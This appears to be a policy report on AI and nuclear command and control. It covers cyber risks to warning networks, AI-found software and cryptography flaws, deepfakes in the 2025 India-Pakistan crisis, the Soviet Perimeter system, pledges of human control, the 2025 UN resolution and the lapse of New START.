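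Many of the sensors and communication links that serve nuclear forces also serve conventional forces. An enemy in a conventional war would have good reason to attack them, and the victim might conclude that the enemy was blinding it before a nuclear strike. Schneider argues that the main danger depends on how a country lays out its nuclear network and whether conventional forces share it.

| | A few large hubs | Many small nodes with several paths between them |
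|---|---|---|
| Nuclear forces only | Deliberate nuclear use, because an attacker can be fairly sure of doing lasting damage | Most resistant to cyberattack, but least efficient and most expensive |
| Shared with conventional forces | Inadvertent use, after an attack on conventional forces also threatens nuclear ones | Accidental use, because complex networks fail in unexpected ways |

These hypotheses come from network theory and have not been tested in a nuclear crisis. They suggest that giving nuclear forces their own network to prevent confusion can backfire if everything on it still passes through one or two hubs.

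### Spying that looks like preparation for a strike

Spying on a network and preparing to disable it both require getting in, learning how it works and staying hidden. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020) points out that the network's operator often cannot tell which is happening. A government that found an intruder in its nuclear command network during a crisis might therefore attack to prevent a strike that nobody was planning. Acton (2020), in *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation*, adds that fear of such operations could push a government to use its weapons before it lost them, even if the operations would work badly in practice.

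How alarming a discovery should be depends on how often the rival spies. Let $w$ be the chance, before the discovery, that the rival is preparing a first strike, and $e$ the chance that a rival with no such plans would be inside the network anyway. If the rival would certainly break in before a strike, and the operator finds spies and attackers equally often, the chance of a strike after the discovery is

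$$\frac{w}{w + e(1-w)}$$

Suppose $w$ is 1 percent. If the rival spies on such networks 90 percent of the time, finding an intruder raises the estimated chance of a strike to only 1.1 percent. If it spies on them 5 percent of the time, the estimate rises to about 17 percent. A mutual promise to stay out of nuclear networks would therefore reduce the number of intrusions but make each detected intrusion more alarming.

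A state that correctly judges an intruder to be only spying still has reason to worry, because the intruder can often use the same access later to do damage. The state might also blame the wrong country. Cortino and Murphy warn that AI-enabled attacks could harass parts of NC3 in ways that look like an assault on nuclear forces, possibly with false signs of who was responsible.

More reassuringly, the studies of past operations, wargames and surveys that Schneider reviews find that cyber operations are not associated with more violent crises. But no publicly known operation has disabled a nuclear command network. When Schneider and colleagues gave wargame players a weapon that might disable one, most teams used it once the rival invaded.

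### AI that finds flaws

AI has made flaws in ordinary software much easier to find. In 2025 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the final of a contest in which AI systems searched widely used programs for flaws that the organisers had planted. The systems found 86 percent of the planted flaws and fixed 68 percent, at an average cost of about $150 per task. They also found 18 real flaws. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

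Software in nuclear networks may be just as flawed, and the OpenBSD case suggests that decades of use don't prove that software is safe. But an attacker must obtain the software or equipment before AI can examine it, and must then find a way into a network that may not be connected to the internet. Public results on browsers cannot show how much AI helps with either step.

### The cryptography findings of December 2026

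On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI about weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Researchers at the two companies had found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models. The flaws are in the mathematics behind the encryption methods, so a software patch cannot remove them. The remedy is to switch to "post-quantum" standards, which cryptographers designed to withstand quantum computers and which do not share these weaknesses. The companies said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public and withheld their methods. They now plan to move their own systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

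VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported that the US government had been in private talks with AI companies since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the government, that they were making much faster progress than expected. They had not cracked encryption, but they thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause the work, and it is unclear whether all of them did. One fear among intelligence officials was that China could steal the work. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, adds, citing The New York Times, that the NSA wanted to confine any remaining research to a small team coordinating with the agency.

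On 2 December the NSA publicly urged operators of national security systems to switch to quantum-resistant encryption faster. Otto (2026) reported in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that officials saw no immediate threat but that researchers expected attacks to improve. According to Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) in *The world is not ending*, Anthropic had said two days earlier that its models had found a theoretical attack on encryption built for the quantum era, but independent cryptographers considered the attack impractical. The joint statement describes that work as unrelated.

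By law, "national security systems" include military command networks, so the NSA's advice probably applies to parts of NC3. But none of these statements mentions nuclear networks, and the companies have not named the methods they found weak. The push towards post-quantum standards suggests that the problem lies in public-key cryptography, which lets two computers agree on a secret key over an open line. If a military delivers secret keys by hand to both ends of a link, a weakness in public-key mathematics would not expose that link. The weakness could still matter if the network used public-key signatures to check that its software updates were genuine.

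A state that could read a rival's messages might learn a good deal about the rival's plans and alert levels, but reading the messages would not block them or stop the rival from retaliating. To send a false order, the state would also need access to the channel and a way past the procedures and people that check orders. The findings therefore strengthen the case for replacing old cryptography in NC3, but they are not evidence that anyone can disable NC3.

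They may affect what rivals believe sooner. Russian and Chinese planners now know that American companies found weaknesses in widely used cryptography, reported them to Washington and kept the methods secret. Planners who assume the worst will suspect that the NSA spent those months using the weaknesses against them. Pimpale and Winter-Levy both expect dangerous reactions to this kind of suspected advantage, whether or not it exists. American planners have a similar worry because, according to the joint statement, American labs are not the only ones doing such research.

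### Patches, spare parts and sealed letters

An attacker who plans to cut off a rival's forces has to keep every necessary way in open until the day of the strike. Suppose the plan depends on ten separate flaws, and each month the defender has a 5 percent chance of closing any one of them, perhaps by accident. The chance that all ten still work after six months is

$$0.95^{10 \times 6} \approx 4.6\%$$

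If AI helps the defender raise the monthly chance to 10 percent, the figure falls to about 0.2 percent. AI would also help the attacker find replacements, so the true figure could be much higher. But the attacker would first have to notice each loss, and could not test the repaired plan on the rival's real network.

The attacker's odds are much better if one flaw is enough. On the same assumptions, a single flaw has a 74 percent chance of surviving six months. Schneider's worst case is a flaw in a part that many weapons share, such as a chip, because an attacker with lasting access to it might feel confident enough to strike first. Hardware flaws are also usually harder to fix than software flaws. Planting such a flaw takes years of work inside a supply chain. Using different parts in different weapons limits how many weapons one flaw can affect, but it costs more and makes the weapons harder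 to maintain.

Patching a nuclear network is also slower and riskier than patching a browser, because the network has to work at every moment and a repair can fail. In June 1980, NORAD's patch for its false missile warnings failed within days, and bomber crews started their engines for a second time. If AI finds flaws faster than engineers can safely test repairs, the number of known but unpatched flaws will grow for a while, and anyone who steals a list of them will know where the network is vulnerable.

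Some states can retaliate even if their central command is destroyed. The best-known arrangement is Britain's letters of last resort. Each new prime minister writes four identical letters by hand, one for the commander of each missile submarine, and the crews keep them sealed in a safe on board. The possible instructions reportedly include retaliating, not retaliating, joining an ally's forces and using the commander's own judgement. Officials destroy the letters unopened when the prime minister leaves office, so their contents stay secret unless a former prime minister reveals them.

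An attacker who silenced every British transmitter would therefore gain very little. About 40 warheads would still be at sea, under instructions the attacker had never seen. Even if the attacker thought there was only a 25 percent chance that the letter ordered retaliation, it would face the same chance of losing dozens of cities or bases.

The commander, however, has to judge largely from silence whether the country still exists, and a cyberattack that cut communications could produce some of the same silence. A fatal mistake is unlikely because a hidden submarine can wait and keep listening, but land-based forces that expect an attack within minutes cannot wait. Schneider warns that if states with such forces respond to cyber threats by handing launch authority to junior commanders and raising alert levels, even a minor intrusion could set off an accidental launch.

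### From a fake to a leader's belief

False sensor data would have to get through the official warning system. An intruder would have to alter what a sensor reports or how a processing centre interprets it, and the result would have to agree with the other sensors. Duty officers would then have to accept it, and the leader would have to believe them. In 1979, a false attack appeared on NORAD's screens, but it did not match the data from satellites and radars, which showed no attack.

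Schneider expects tampering with one sensor to usually fail in the same way. She worries more about the processing centres, where operators may not understand the algorithms that combine the data, and where small changes could make them distrust everything they see. She considers attacks on data the most likely and most dangerous kind, although she notes that people have so far been very cautious about nuclear alarms. Distrust is fairly safe for a government that can wait for more evidence, but one that doubts it could retaliate after a first strike may respond to unreliable warnings by raising its alert level.

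A fake video can reach a leader without entering any military network. Someone posts it, popular accounts repeat it, television channels report it, and a leader or adviser may see it before intelligence staff have checked it. A video alone seems very unlikely to make a government launch nuclear weapons, but it could change how leaders interpret an alarm that comes at the same time. In the earlier example, a peacetime alarm from one sensor had a 1 percent chance of being real. If a fake convinces a leader that the daily chance of attack is one in 10,000 instead of one in a million, the same alarm will seem about 50 percent likely to be real.

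A fake can also put pressure on a leader who knows it is false. In the earlier example of a nuclear threat, a government should back down once the chance of nuclear use passes 5 percent. If voters believe in an invented atrocity, backing down does the government more harm. If that harm doubles, the government will tolerate a risk of up to 10 percent. Better sensors would not help, because the pressure comes from what voters believe rather than from an error in the warning system.

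AI could bring deepfakes from public channels into official ones. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* warns that AI already supports intelligence analysis and could influence how leaders interpret warnings and judge an adversary's intentions. If an intelligence agency used AI to summarise online posts, a deepfake could reach a leader's briefing without any analyst having watched it.

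### India and Pakistan in May 2025

India and Pakistan, both nuclear-armed, fought amid large amounts of fabricated news in May 2025. Gunmen had killed 26 people near Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir, in April. India blamed Pakistan and attacked targets there on 7 May, and the two countries exchanged air, missile and drone strikes until a ceasefire on 10 May.

The best-documented deepfake showed the Pakistani military's chief spokesman, Ahmed Sharif Chaudhry, admitting the loss of two fighter jets. Its makers put a cloned voice over footage of a 2024 press conference. The video had about 700,000 views on X before a warning note appeared under it, and several Indian news outlets reported the admission as real. Open-source investigators at Bellingcat exposed the deepfake by finding the original footage.

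At least one senior official either believed a fabricated news story or was willing to act as if he did. A few days after the ceasefire, Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, told the Senate that Britain's Daily Telegraph had called his country's air force the undisputed king of the skies. The newspaper had not printed this. Dar was apparently quoting a fabricated front page, which the Pakistani newspaper Dawn identified as fake, partly from its spelling mistakes.

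Other false stories did not need AI. Indian television channels reported a naval attack on the port of Karachi that never happened, and people passed off video game clips as combat footage. The most directly nuclear rumour was that India had hit a nuclear storage site in Pakistan's Kirana Hills and caused a radiation leak. An Indian air marshal denied striking the site, and the International Atomic Energy Agency said it knew of no leak from any Pakistani nuclear facility.

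These cases are evidence that fakes can add to public pressure during a crisis. Indian viewers heard of victories that had not happened, which could have made a ceasefire harder to accept, though both governments accepted one. No public evidence suggests that a fake deceived a warning system, or that either government mistook one for a warning of nuclear attack or changed its nuclear alert because of one. Journalists took hours or days to expose the fakes, while a missile could fly between the two countries in minutes. If a government had mistaken a fake for an attack warning, only a quick check through official channels, such as a hotline, could have corrected the error in time.

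### Why so few cases are public

Governments keep nearly all the evidence on NC3 secret. Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* notes that the US military tests its nuclear command links regularly, including with simulated missile launches twice a year, but classifies the results. Outsiders therefore do not know how likely an order is to get through even in normal conditions, and know even less about how the links would perform under cyberattack or how the military measures the reliability of AI software. Schneider complains that much of the academic work on the subject rests on unfounded hypotheses about what cyberweapons can do and how leaders would respond.

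The lack of known disasters is weak evidence of safety, because a government that finds an intruder has reason to hide its weakness, and the intruder has reason to hide its access. If outsiders learn of one serious intrusion in ten, then even after 28 such intrusions there would be a 5 percent chance that the public had heard of none. Even the American false alarm of May 1980, which involved no enemy, stayed secret for 32 years.

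## What nuclear states have automated and what they have promised

A government that fears losing its leaders in a first strike can arrange in advance for its forces to retaliate without them. The Soviet Union partly automated that arrangement with Perimeter, a system that entered service in 1985 and is often called Dead Hand by Western writers. Perimeter had a human in the loop, so asking whether later promises of human control would prohibit a system like it helps clarify what those promises rule out.

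### Perimeter and the officers in the bunker

Most of what outsiders know about Perimeter comes from Valery Yarynich, a Soviet colonel who worked on missile command links, and from the American analyst Bruce Blair and the journalist David Hoffman. By their account, it worked in five steps:

1. In a crisis, Soviet leaders switched the system on, which gave advance permission to retaliate.
2. Sensors looked for the light, radiation and ground shock of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
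3. If they found explosions, the system checked its links to the General Staff. If the links still worked, it did nothing.
4. If the links were dead, authority to launch passed to a few duty officers in a deep bunker.
5. If the officers went ahead, they fired command rockets, which flew over the country and radioed launch orders to the surviving missiles.

Soviet planners also considered a version without the officers but rejected it.

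Perimeter was meant to raise $c$, the share of surviving weapons that receive a launch order. If an attack on Moscow would have cut $c$ to 10 percent and Perimeter kept it at 80 percent, eight times as many weapons could have been fired. Yarynich thought Perimeter made the Soviet Union safer, because a leader with a doubtful warning could switch it on and wait for proof. It would also have stayed idle during the false alarms of 1979, 1980, 1983 and 1995, because no nuclear weapons had exploded. But the Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, so it could not deter American leaders during the eight years before Blair described it publicly in 1993.

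Russia still appears to have the system. The commander of its missile forces, Sergei Karakaev, told a newspaper in 2011 that Perimeter existed and was on duty. Viktor Yesin, a retired general, said in 2018 that Russia had improved it. In 2025 former president Dmitry Medvedev alluded to the Dead Hand in an online quarrel with President Trump, who then announced that he was repositioning two submarines. None of these remarks shows whether the officers are still in the bunker or whether the system now uses AI.

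### The proposal for an American dead hand

In 2019 two American deterrence specialists, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, argued on the website War on the Rocks that the United States needed a dead hand of its own. They wrote that hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles could leave a president too little time to detect an attack, decide and give an order. They suggested an AI system that would detect the attack and direct the response according to decisions the president had already made.

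Luke O'Brien replied on the same website that an American dead hand should remain "a dead issue". Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan then ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center and was one of the military's strongest supporters of AI, but he said nuclear command and control was the one area where he would hesitate to use it.

Lowther and McGiffin were right that time is short. A missile fired from a nearby submarine can leave a president no time to decide on a launch before impact. But the United States does not have to launch before impact, because each of its missile submarines at sea carries dozens of warheads. The government can prepare for the loss of its leaders by spreading out the president's successors or copying Britain's sealed letters. A false alarm could also set off the proposed American system, because it would have to act on warning data to launch before the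 incoming missiles hit. Perimeter was safer in this respect because it waited for explosions. Some of Schwartz and Horowitz's surveys found that an automated threat can make an opponent more willing to back down, but the proposal's stated purpose was to guarantee retaliation, which American submarines already do.

### What the three largest powers are adding

American officials speak openly about AI, though in general terms. *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball, 2026) quotes two heads of Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces. In October 2024 one said that advanced AI would provide "decision advantage" and allow closer integration of conventional and nuclear capabilities. In March 2026 his successor told Congress that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the command's mission, helping it interpret vast streams of data. Neither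 statement places AI in the chain that carries a launch order. The Pentagon has also announced plans for AI that would identify missile threats, a role closer to that chain.

There is less public evidence of AI in nuclear operations than the Arms Control Association's *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations* suggests when it describes nuclear-armed states as "rapidly integrating" the technology. Scharre and Depp found that nuclear uses of AI were a lower priority at the Pentagon, and a headquarters can use AI throughout its staff work without changing its launch procedures. Kimball also warns that algorithms could offer a president nuclear and non-nuclear options for responding to an attack. That is a reasonable inference from plans for faster targeting, but no official he quotes has announced such a system.

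China has published principles but few details, so outsiders have to infer the rest. In a November 2025 white paper, it called for keeping "all relevant weapons systems" under human control to prevent unauthorised actions. Chinese military writers discuss AI in command at length, mostly for conventional war. If China adopts launch on warning, it will have a stronger reason to automate the analysis of warnings, but this is a prediction based on incentives and does not show that China has done so.

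Russia has disclosed the least about AI, although it has the best-known automated system. Its uncrewed nuclear torpedo shows that it is willing to let a machine carry a warhead over a long distance. The torpedo's design does not show whether software could ever launch it.

### Promises from 2022 to 2025

In August 2022, Britain, France and the United States submitted a working paper to a review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). They promised to keep human control over "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use. The word "informing" appears to include the assessment of warnings. Later statements by other governments, and some by these three, have been narrower.

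Diplomats tried to get more countries to adopt the 2022 wording. At a summit in Seoul in September 2024, attended by nearly 100 countries, officials adopted a non-binding blueprint that included it. Fortune's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024) reported that China did not sign. According to Kimball, the original 2023 draft of an American-led declaration on military AI had a sentence on nuclear weapons, but the published version did not.

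Two months after Seoul, President Biden and President Xi affirmed in Lima "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The Honolulu Star-Advertiser reported that China's official summary echoed the point. The wording covers the decision but not whatever informs it, which may be why Xi could accept it. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* noted that the Biden administration had issued a memorandum the month before barring the use of AI to get around launch procedures, so the Americans gave up nothing. The Star's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024) reported that the statement did not come from concern that either country was about to hand over control.

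Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* points out that the 2024 statement was not a formal agreement and that neither country made its restraint conditional on the other's. The two governments negotiated when and where to announce a policy that each already preferred. Cheating is therefore unlikely while that preference lasts, but the statement would do little to restrain a government that had come to fear for its second-strike capability and wanted a machine that could respond faster.

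Congress adopted its own version in section 1638 of the defence act for fiscal 2025, declaring that the use of AI should not weaken the rule that carrying out a president's decision on nuclear weapons takes "positive human actions". The section is a statement of policy, and its language about human action applies to carrying out an order, after the president has been briefed and has decided. Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu have proposed a bill that would also require human oversight of the processes that inform a launch decision. In July 2026 Kimball was still calling for new national legislation, arguing that a government can change its policies and executive orders too easily.

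### The vote on resolution 80/23

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in nuclear command, by 118 votes to 9 with 44 abstentions. The resolution, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), demands human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, whether or not they include AI. It also urges nuclear states to publish policies affirming that such systems will not "autonomously initiate" decisions on nuclear use, to implement those policies, and to report voluntarily on how they do so. It is not legally binding.

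No nuclear-armed state voted for it. The table shows each state's vote and a recent promise, as collected in the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. The reasons come from researchers at RSIS, a graduate school of international studies in Singapore.

| State | Promise | Vote | Reason reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A human "in the loop" for informing and executing the president's decisions (2026) | Against | Text left out AI's potential benefits for NC3 |
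| United Kingdom | Human control of all critical actions (2022) | Against | Same as the United States |
| France | Human control of all critical actions (2022) | Against | Same as the United States |
| Russia | Human judgement plays "a decisive role" (2026) | Against | Nuclear states should discuss the matter among themselves first |
| China | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons (2024) | Abstained | Similar to those of the other nuclear states |
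| India | Nuclear decisions "will remain under human control" (2026) | Abstained | None |
| Pakistan | Supports "meaningful human control" over nuclear use | Abstained | Text ignored risks outside NC3 and differences between states' practices |
| Israel | None | Against | None |
| North Korea | None | Against | None |

Britain, France and the United States therefore voted against a demand that sounds much like their own promise. Their stated objection is accurate to a point, since the resolution mentions benefits of AI only for disarmament and its verification. RSIS suspects that, more broadly, nuclear states want to stop even non-binding texts from creating expectations about how they run their forces. Russia wants discussion to come first, but the Arms Control Association finds no active talks among the major nuclear states on how to put human control into practice, which makes Russia's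 reason less persuasive.

The American vote also fits a general dislike of UN oversight of AI. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* reports that on the same day the Assembly passed a broader resolution on military AI by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. The United States opposed this resolution, though it had supported a similar one in 2024. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) quotes the American delegation's warning that the resolution could lead to a "global governance regime" with centralised control over the technology. Britain and France neither opposed the broader resolution nor abstained on it, so they do seem to have objected to the nuclear one in particular.

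North Korea is the most troubling of the states that have made no promise. A law it adopted in 2022 provides for an immediate, "automatic" nuclear strike if an attack endangers its command system. "Automatic" may mean only that officers would follow orders without waiting for Kim Jong Un, rather than that a machine would launch the strike. Either way, North Korea has announced that its forces could treat Kim's silence as permission to launch, which is close to the rule behind Perimeter.

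### What Bessent said after Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports two versions of the agreement from that interview. One is that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". The other is that no major military operation should begin without human involvement.

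The first version covers every military decision, and the second covers only major operations. Neither mentions nuclear weapons, although a nuclear launch would count as major. "Involved" is weaker than "control," the word used in 2024. Perimeter would meet the "involved" standard, because leaders switched it on and officers fired the rockets. A fully automatic system might meet it too, if the person who activated it days earlier counted as involved.

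The public account of the agreement comes from Bessent's interview, not from a joint text, so it is unclear which version the two leaders accepted and whether Xi would describe it as Bessent did. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the agreement would work. China's account of earlier talks, in September, used the phrase "always under human control" (Stan, 2026, *‘Always under human control’*), so both sides probably accept the general idea.

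The United States and China could work out the details in a bilateral dialogue that the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). In Shenzhen, Trump and Xi also joined Vladimir Putin in promising talks on nuclear risks, but they gave no time frame (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*). Binding international rules look less likely. Trump and Xi took opposing positions on global AI regulation that same week (Euronews, 2026, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*), and both countries had declined to join a declaration on military AI at a summit in Spain earlier in the year (Geopolitechs, *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*).

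### What a person needs besides a button

Under the Pentagon's 2012 definition, a human is "in the loop" if a weapon can attack only targets that an operator has selected and authorised. A human "on the loop" can stop the weapon but does not have to approve each attack. Neither phrase specifies how well the human can judge what the machine presents.

A government could truthfully say that it keeps a human in the loop whether that ability is strong or weak, but the risk of a mistaken launch would differ greatly. In the earlier example of a system with one false alarm every 27 years, leaders who acted on one false alarm in 1,000 would launch by mistake about once in 27,000 years. If the person who must approve a launch is rushed, sees only the machine's display and catches half of the false alarms, a mistaken launch would happen about once in 55 years.

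Time is the hardest thing to provide because missile flight times limit it. Kimball wants nuclear states to give up postures that call for prompt retaliation, which would help even if they used no AI. A president who plans to ride out an attack can spend an hour examining a doubtful warning, but one who has only ten minutes may have to trust the people or machines that have already interpreted the data.

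The person also needs information that has not all passed through the same model. Separate sensor feeds would help, but leaders rely on more than warning data. In *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration* (2026), the retired general argued that the gravest risks may come from AI that changes what commanders believe and how fast they act, but has no authority over a weapon. Much of that AI would belong to conventional forces. Suppose a model built to track ordinary army units classifies a rival's routine dispersal of missile trucks as preparation for a launch. The president hears this from a trusted adviser and later approves a strike, even though no software in the nuclear command system has failed and no promise has been broken.

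Shanahan separates nuclear command and control, the exercise of authority over the forces, from the hardware and software that make it possible, and advanced AI can affect each differently. The Biden-Xi statement protects that authority, but most of the plausible failures he describes start in the hardware and software or outside them. He thought the case for caution was as strong in this area as in any other. In an earlier article for the Arms Control Association, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, he warned that small failures could compound one another and that no current simulation captures the whole system in a real crisis. Exercises and wargames are therefore necessary but cannot prove the system safe.

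Authority to refuse is harder for governments to grant, because an officer who can reject a mistaken order can also reject a valid one. Suppose two officers must both agree to a launch, and each independently refuses half of all mistaken orders and 5 percent of valid ones. Together they stop 75 percent of the mistaken orders and nearly 10 percent of the valid ones. A government that worries mainly about accidents would accept that, but one that doubts its deterrent or its officers' obedience might prefer to remove the officers, as Horowitz warned. The United States asks its launch crews to check whether an order is genuine, not whether it is wise, so they exercise less judgement than their presence suggests.

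Kimball's most specific proposals are limits on AI that he calls "firebreaks". AI that helps with early warning should have no physical connection to launch authority. AI should also not choose targets for nuclear war plans or devise new plans during a nuclear war. The first rule is fairly easy to define and would prevent a machine from launching weapons by itself, though the president could still receive a wrong assessment from it. The second rule would limit AI's role in preparing attack options, but it is harder to define because computers have helped to prepare American nuclear war plans since the Cold War, and planners would have to agree on which of their programs count as AI.

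### What outsiders can see

Outside analysts can count silos and submarines, watch missile tests, and read budgets, contracts, laws and testimony. They can also follow officials' promises and diplomats' votes. But they cannot see whether software or a person first identifies a signal as a possible missile, because the antennas and bunkers look the same either way.

Inspectors could not easily verify that humans control a state's nuclear weapons. A technician can replace software in minutes and change it back before the next visit, whereas a missile launcher is large and takes months to build. Even an honest state would hesitate to show its code, because a rival who understood how the system recognises an attack could work out how to fool it. Human control also depends on how officers behave in practice, and an inspector who confirms that a console has a "reject" button might not learn whether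 any officer would dare to press it.

Governments have struggled even to agree on what they would check. In a 2024 submission to the UN, Russia called human control an important constraint but opposed putting terms such as "meaningful human control" and "explainability" into international agreements, because international law does not define them clearly. The objection is self-serving, but two states could indeed agree to the same phrase and mean different things by it.

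Perimeter had bunkers, radio links and rockets that Soviet engineers had to test in flight, yet outsiders did not understand the system until after the Soviet Union collapsed. A classifier added to an existing warning centre would leave far fewer traces, so it would be easier to conceal.

States could still exchange useful information without revealing their code. Kimball proposes that they regularly report to a standing group of government experts about the AI tools in their command systems and the precautions they take. A state could tell the group which steps need a person's approval, how many minutes that person has to decide, and whether a separate sensor feed exists. Rivals could compare the answers with what they learn from exercises, intelligence and former officers. This would not catch a careful liar, but each government would have to work out its own answers before reporting them.

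## The treaty record from SALT to the 2026 Shenzhen summit

Promises about software are hard to check, but satellites and inspectors can count silos, submarines and bombers. From 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, relied on such counts to limit their arsenals by treaty. SALT stands for Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, ABM for anti-ballistic missile, INF for intermediate-range nuclear forces and START for Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty.

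| Agreement | What it did | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| SALT I, 1972 | Froze the number of long-range missile launchers | Ran out in 1977 |
| ABM Treaty, 1972 | Limited missile defences to two sites on each side, later one | The United States withdrew in 2002 |
| SALT II, 1979 | Capped missile launchers and bombers at 2,400 on each side | The US Senate never ratified it |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Eliminated ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres | The United States withdrew in 2019, accusing Russia of cheating |
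| START, 1991 | Capped each side at 6,000 warheads on long-range missiles and bombers | Expired in December 2009 |
| Open Skies, 1992 | Let members fly unarmed observation aircraft over each other's territory | The United States left in 2020 and Russia in 2021 |
| New START, 2010 | Capped each side at 1,550 deployed long-range warheads | Expired on 5 February 2026 |

The treaty cap on strategic (long-range) nuclear weapons first lapsed in 1977, when SALT I expired, although the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* calls the end of New START the first time since 1972 without one. SALT II never took effect, largely because the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan before the US Senate had voted on it. The US and Soviet governments still kept close to the SALT limits until 1986. Russia proposed similar informal restraint when New START was about to expire.

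### New START's limits and inspections

Under New START, each side could deploy its 1,550 strategic warheads on no more than 700 missiles and bombers. A further cap of 800 covered both deployed and non-deployed launchers and bombers, to stop either side from keeping spares ready for a rapid expansion. *New START on the Brink* (Liang and Kimball, 2026) puts the warhead limit about 30 percent below the 2,200 set by a 2002 treaty, which had added no verification. Each bomber counted as one warhead, however many it could carry. This partly explains why SIPRI could count 1,770 deployed American warheads without implying a violation. The treaty did not limit short-range weapons, warheads in storage or missile defences.

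Under New START, the United States and Russia made 18 inspection visits a year before the pandemic, according to *Nukes Without Limits?* (2026), a set of interviews by the Council on Foreign Relations. They also exchanged data, promised not to interfere with each other's satellites and took disputes to a standing commission. Negotiators even specified that inspectors could bring "two rolls of adhesive tape". The treaty was the first to let inspectors count the warheads on a missile. A few such counts can deter large-scale cheating. If one missile in ten carried too many warheads and inspectors checked ten missiles a year at random, they would have a 65 percent chance of catching at least one violation in the first year and an 88 percent chance within two years.

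Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation and stopped exchanging data, and the United States responded in kind. Putin's conditions for returning were that Washington end its support for Ukraine and that Britain and France join arms-control talks. Russia said it would still keep to the treaty's limits. In January 2025 the State Department assessed "with high confidence" that Russia had not exceeded them on a large scale, though it might have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number during parts of 2024.

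### Three positions in February 2026

In September 2025 Putin offered to observe the limits for another year if the United States did the same. The offer did not include verification. Trump said it sounded like a good idea but never formally replied. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (Liang 2026) reports that the two sides discussed a six-month arrangement in Abu Dhabi, which Russia confirmed and American officials did not.

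Washington wanted a new treaty covering all Russian nuclear weapons, including short-range ones, of which Russia has many more than the United States. It also wanted to address the growth of China's arsenal. Russia said it would respect the old limits only as long as the United States did, and Sergey Ryabkov, a deputy foreign minister, wanted far-reaching changes in American policy towards Russia before any talks on strategic stability. China refused to join disarmament negotiations "at this stage", saying the two larger powers had a special responsibility to cut first, and urged Washington to accept Putin's offer.

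The United States and Russia can now expand their deployed arsenals faster than they can build missiles, by loading stored warheads onto the missiles and bombers they already have. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the United States could put hundreds of weapons on bombers within days or weeks, add 400 to 500 warheads to submarines over many months, and add up to 400 to land-based missiles more slowly. Russia has similar options. Full loading would nearly double both deployed arsenals, but the Federation considers it highly unlikely.

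### The review conference in May

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) is still in force. It obliges its five recognised nuclear states to pursue disarmament and its other members not to acquire nuclear weapons. Members meet about every five years to review the treaty and try to agree on a final document by consensus. The review conference in New York ended without one on 22 May 2026, as the conferences of 2015 and 2022 had.

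The most visible dispute was between the United States and Iran. The conference's president, Do Hung Viet, said "a very important reason" for the failure was a clause stating that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons", according to AP's *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement*. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, argues that a single regional issue caused the deadlock all three times and that review conferences should not focus on such issues.

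Others see deeper causes. Elbahtimy, in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*, recalls that the clashes of 2015 and 2022 hid wide disappointment with weak drafts. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) blames both the Iran war and the five nuclear powers' resistance to serious disarmament talks. The 2026 draft fits this explanation because it promised so little that governments had few reasons to compromise over Iran. It was only eight pages long, according to *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026), and Perry World House notes that the chair had reduced it to the treaty's most basic principles.

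### Shenzhen, 19 November 2026

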